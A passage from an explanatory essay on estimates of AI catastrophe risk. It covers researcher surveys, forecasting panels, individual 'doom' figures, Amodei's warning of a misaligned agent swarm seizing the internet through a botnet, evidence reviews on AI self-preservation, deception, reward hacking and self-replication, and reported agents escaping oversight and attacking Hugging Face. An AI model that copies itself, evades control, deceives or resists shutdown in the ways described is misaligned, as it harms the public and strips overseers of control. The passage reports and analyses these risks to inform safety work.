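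The other complaint is that nobody has any basis for numbers like 40% and 65%, so their product looks more exact than it is. The 5.1% figure does look too exact, and Carlsmith never claimed otherwise. He said he hoped to lay the arguments out in a way that made debate productive, and the numbers help with that. For example, two people who disagree only about the fifth claim can focus on it instead of arguing about all six.

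### What surveys have asked

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues conducted the best-known survey of AI researchers, which they published in 2024. Of the 2,778 researchers surveyed, 1,321 gave a probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates. For example, if four in five researchers had said 5% and the rest 61%, the median would also be 5% and the mean 16.2%.

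This question set no deadline, counted disempowerment together with extinction, and didn't require AI to be out of control, so a dictator who used AI to enslave everyone would count. Researchers also answered differently worded questions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that on one of them, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

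Survey results depend on who answers as much as on how the question is worded. Before a public event at Harvard on AI and existential risk, the organisers asked the audience a similar question, and the mean answer was 50.5%. People who choose to attend such an event are not a random sample. AI researchers who return a long questionnaire may not be either, although self-selection probably has a smaller effect on their answers.

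The 2023 results are old for this field. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the same survey ran again in 2024, with results "coming soon". Another team recently asked 241 language models Grace's question. The models typically answered 10%, and almost all named loss of control as the most likely cause (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). This is weak evidence because the models learned from much the same writing, so they are nothing like 241 independent experts.

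A newer panel forecast damaging events separately from global catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports what AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding forecasting records) expected in May and June 2026, just before the break-ins became public. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. If such an event did happen, experts gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035 and a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. The causes they named most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

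The panel thought a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years was much less likely:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. Agents already run for days without supervision, which doesn't fit the slow scenario well, but AI is still far from matching the best humans at physical work. Forecasters disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a larger one.

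Even the larger event falls short of extinction, and it could happen without AI escaping anyone's control, for example in a war fought with AI weapons. So people who expect AI to do great damage may still think a rogue AI catastrophe is very unlikely.

### From near zero to near certainty

Grey and Segerie list individual estimates of the probability of "doom" from AI. These range from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, with Yudkowsky above 95%. Grey and Segerie warn that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others use it to mean permanent disempowerment.

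The list gives Christiano's estimate as 46%, for example, but in his 2023 post *My views on "doom"* that was the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain that everyone will die if people build superintelligence with anything like present methods. That doesn't mean they are nearly certain everyone will die, because people might not build it, and they hope nobody will.

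Several researchers at leading AI companies gave high estimates of the risk in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He also said that current risks were low and that the danger lay in future AI without proper safeguards (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*).

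*Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

Deadlines make these numbers hard to compare, so the last column below gives the constant yearly chance that would add up to each estimate.

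| Event | Whose estimate | Estimate | Yearly equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI event killing 50 people or costing $100 billion | Forecasting Research Institute's median expert | 62% by 2050 | 3.9% |
| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, if progress is rapid | The same panel | 5% by 2050 | 0.2% |
| Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | Carlsmith, 2022 | Above 10% by 2070 | Above 0.2% |
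| Human extinction | Hubinger | Above 10% in ten years | Above 1% |
| Human extinction, without regulation or a slowdown | Williams | 70% in three years | 33% |

The real risk would change from year to year, but the column shows that "10%" can mean very different things. Hubinger's figure implies about five times as much risk per year as Carlsmith's, and Williams's implies about thirty times as much as Hubinger's. People who work on AI safety have thought about the question more than most people, but they also chose the work partly because they were worried. Their estimates are judgments, and an average of them would still be a judgment rather than a measurement.

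### Six to twelve months?

The most prominent forecast of an outbreak came from Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He imagined a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face but more capable. He worried that within six to twelve months (by some time between March and September 2027), such a swarm might be able to seize control of the whole internet through a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked machines that obey whoever hijacked them. He thought it might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

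This forecast describes what a swarm could do but gives no probability that one will do it. It assumes that capabilities keep growing quickly and that developers fail to fix the misalignment. To support the first assumption, Amodei pointed to AI's growing role in building its successors, which he said had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. Companies can change whether the second holds, and he wrote the essay to ask them to. He wanted outside evaluators working inside every leading company, then an agreement among companies in democracies to limit the pace of progress, and finally an agreement with authoritarian governments. If no swarm has taken over the internet by September 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the warning was wrong or people acted on it.

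*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports both the CEO's claim and security specialists' quick reaction to it. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched", and complained that anyone can invent science-fiction plots if they don't have to show how the world would get from the present to that point. Numa Dhamani of iVerify said that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive because it consists of many different networks and technologies. Dhamani thought it more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice.

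Rahul Madduluri of Doppel answered that swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage, and would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. In 2024, a faulty update from one such provider, the security company CrowdStrike, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks around the world, as Ortutay recalls. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the total. An attacker could therefore do enormous damage while controlling only a small part of the internet.

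Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, raised a more technical objection. He called an AI swarm's need for a model and the compute to run it "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". An ordinary botnet costs almost nothing to run. If a swarm uses a commercial model, the company that provides it can cut off access, and if it uses an open-weight model, somebody has to pay for the hardware.

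The need for powerful computers limits a swarm less than it seems to, because not every hijacked machine has to run the model. Like the worm that Guan and colleagues built, a swarm could run its model on a few powerful computers and use them to direct many weaker machines. But defenders could then look for those few computers and try to cut them off, much as they cut the Conficker worm off from its makers.

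The critics have the stronger argument about the entire internet, for which Amodei gave no step-by-step account. His warning of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage is more credible. That would be at least twenty times the White House estimate for NotPetya, but NotPetya was a single worm with a fixed method of attack. An outbreak that damaging would easily count as a major harm event for the forecasting panel, but it would fall far short of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

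### What the reviews of the evidence found

Another approach is to grade the evidence instead of estimating probabilities. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) grades 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI escape control, such as self-preservation, strategic deception and autonomous replication. Three raters judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory.

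They concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible", by which they mean that the evidence points towards the risk but has serious weaknesses, not that the risk is small. They declined to combine the eight grades into an overall probability because nobody has a tested model of how the properties work together. Anyone who multiplies the chances of several steps is relying on such a model.

Uuk and colleagues graded reward hacking, self-preservation and deception "weakly plausible". Both studies of self-preservation put models in artificial crises and gave them strong hints about what was at stake, so the models may have been role-playing. They graded autonomous replication lower, as "speculative", after assessing only two studies of it. The Fudan experiments, in which models copied themselves on a machine they already controlled, counted in favour, and RepliBench, in which models failed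 important parts of the task, counted against. Under the scoring rules, two studies of similar quality with opposing results lead to a grade of "speculative", though these two tested different things.

That grade is out of date because Uuk and colleagues stopped looking for studies in August 2025, so they didn't assess the Palisade experiments, the worm that planned its own attacks or the summer's break-ins. Adding the first two would probably raise replication to "weakly plausible" under the same rules, since most of the evidence would then point in the same direction. The grade probably wouldn't go higher, because in both cases the researchers planted the weaknesses their agents exploited. Uuk and colleagues note that the best evidence may be impossible to get, because no responsible researcher would release a self-replicating AI on the real internet to see what happens.

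The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and many governments back, has been more reassuring about current systems. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes the report's 2025 edition as finding "broad consensus" that AI at the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control, though experts disagreed about how likely it was to happen later. The 2026 edition, published in February, again judged that current systems lacked those capabilities, but noted that they were improving at relevant skills such as working autonomously.

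The break-ins that followed don't clearly refute this. The Singapore document defines loss of control as AI operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". OpenAI lost track of its agents for days, but it could switch them off once it knew what they were doing.

### Why safety rules gave replication less weight

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, in which they name dangerous abilities and say what they will do if a model has them. The early frameworks covered replication. Anthropic's first, from September 2023, made it a threshold for stricter safeguards. OpenAI's, from that December, tracked "model autonomy", which included a model's ability to copy itself and keep running outside the company. Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, had a threshold for models that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of themselves on rented hardware.

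All three later gave replication less weight. In October 2024, Anthropic turned its replication threshold into a checkpoint. Reaching it called for more testing and faster preparation, but no longer triggered stricter safeguards automatically. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that can automate AI research. Google DeepMind's revised framework of February 2025 had no replication threshold, but it added thresholds for models able to reason about undermining human control.

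OpenAI gave the most explicit reasons. Under the framework it has used since April 2025, it fully tracks an ability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to repair. OpenAI decided that replication did not yet meet this standard and made it a subject for further research. METR had also given the threat lower priority, because it thought a model might do more harm inside the company that developed it than outside.

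These reasons were sensible in 2024 and early 2025, when models still failed at important parts of copying themselves. The experiments of 2026 weakened the argument that the harm is hard to measure. Yet that year Anthropic removed replication from its thresholds, and attention shifted to loss of control as a whole. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed mandatory testing of powerful models by qualified outsiders for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The European Union's Code of Practice also requires developers to assess loss of control.

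This broader category has the advantage of including cases like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which did their damage without copying any weights. But a company that tests only its own closed models for loss of control can miss the easiest route to a spreading population, an open-weight model that somebody else released. Such a model has to be tested before release, because no later safeguard can reach the copies.
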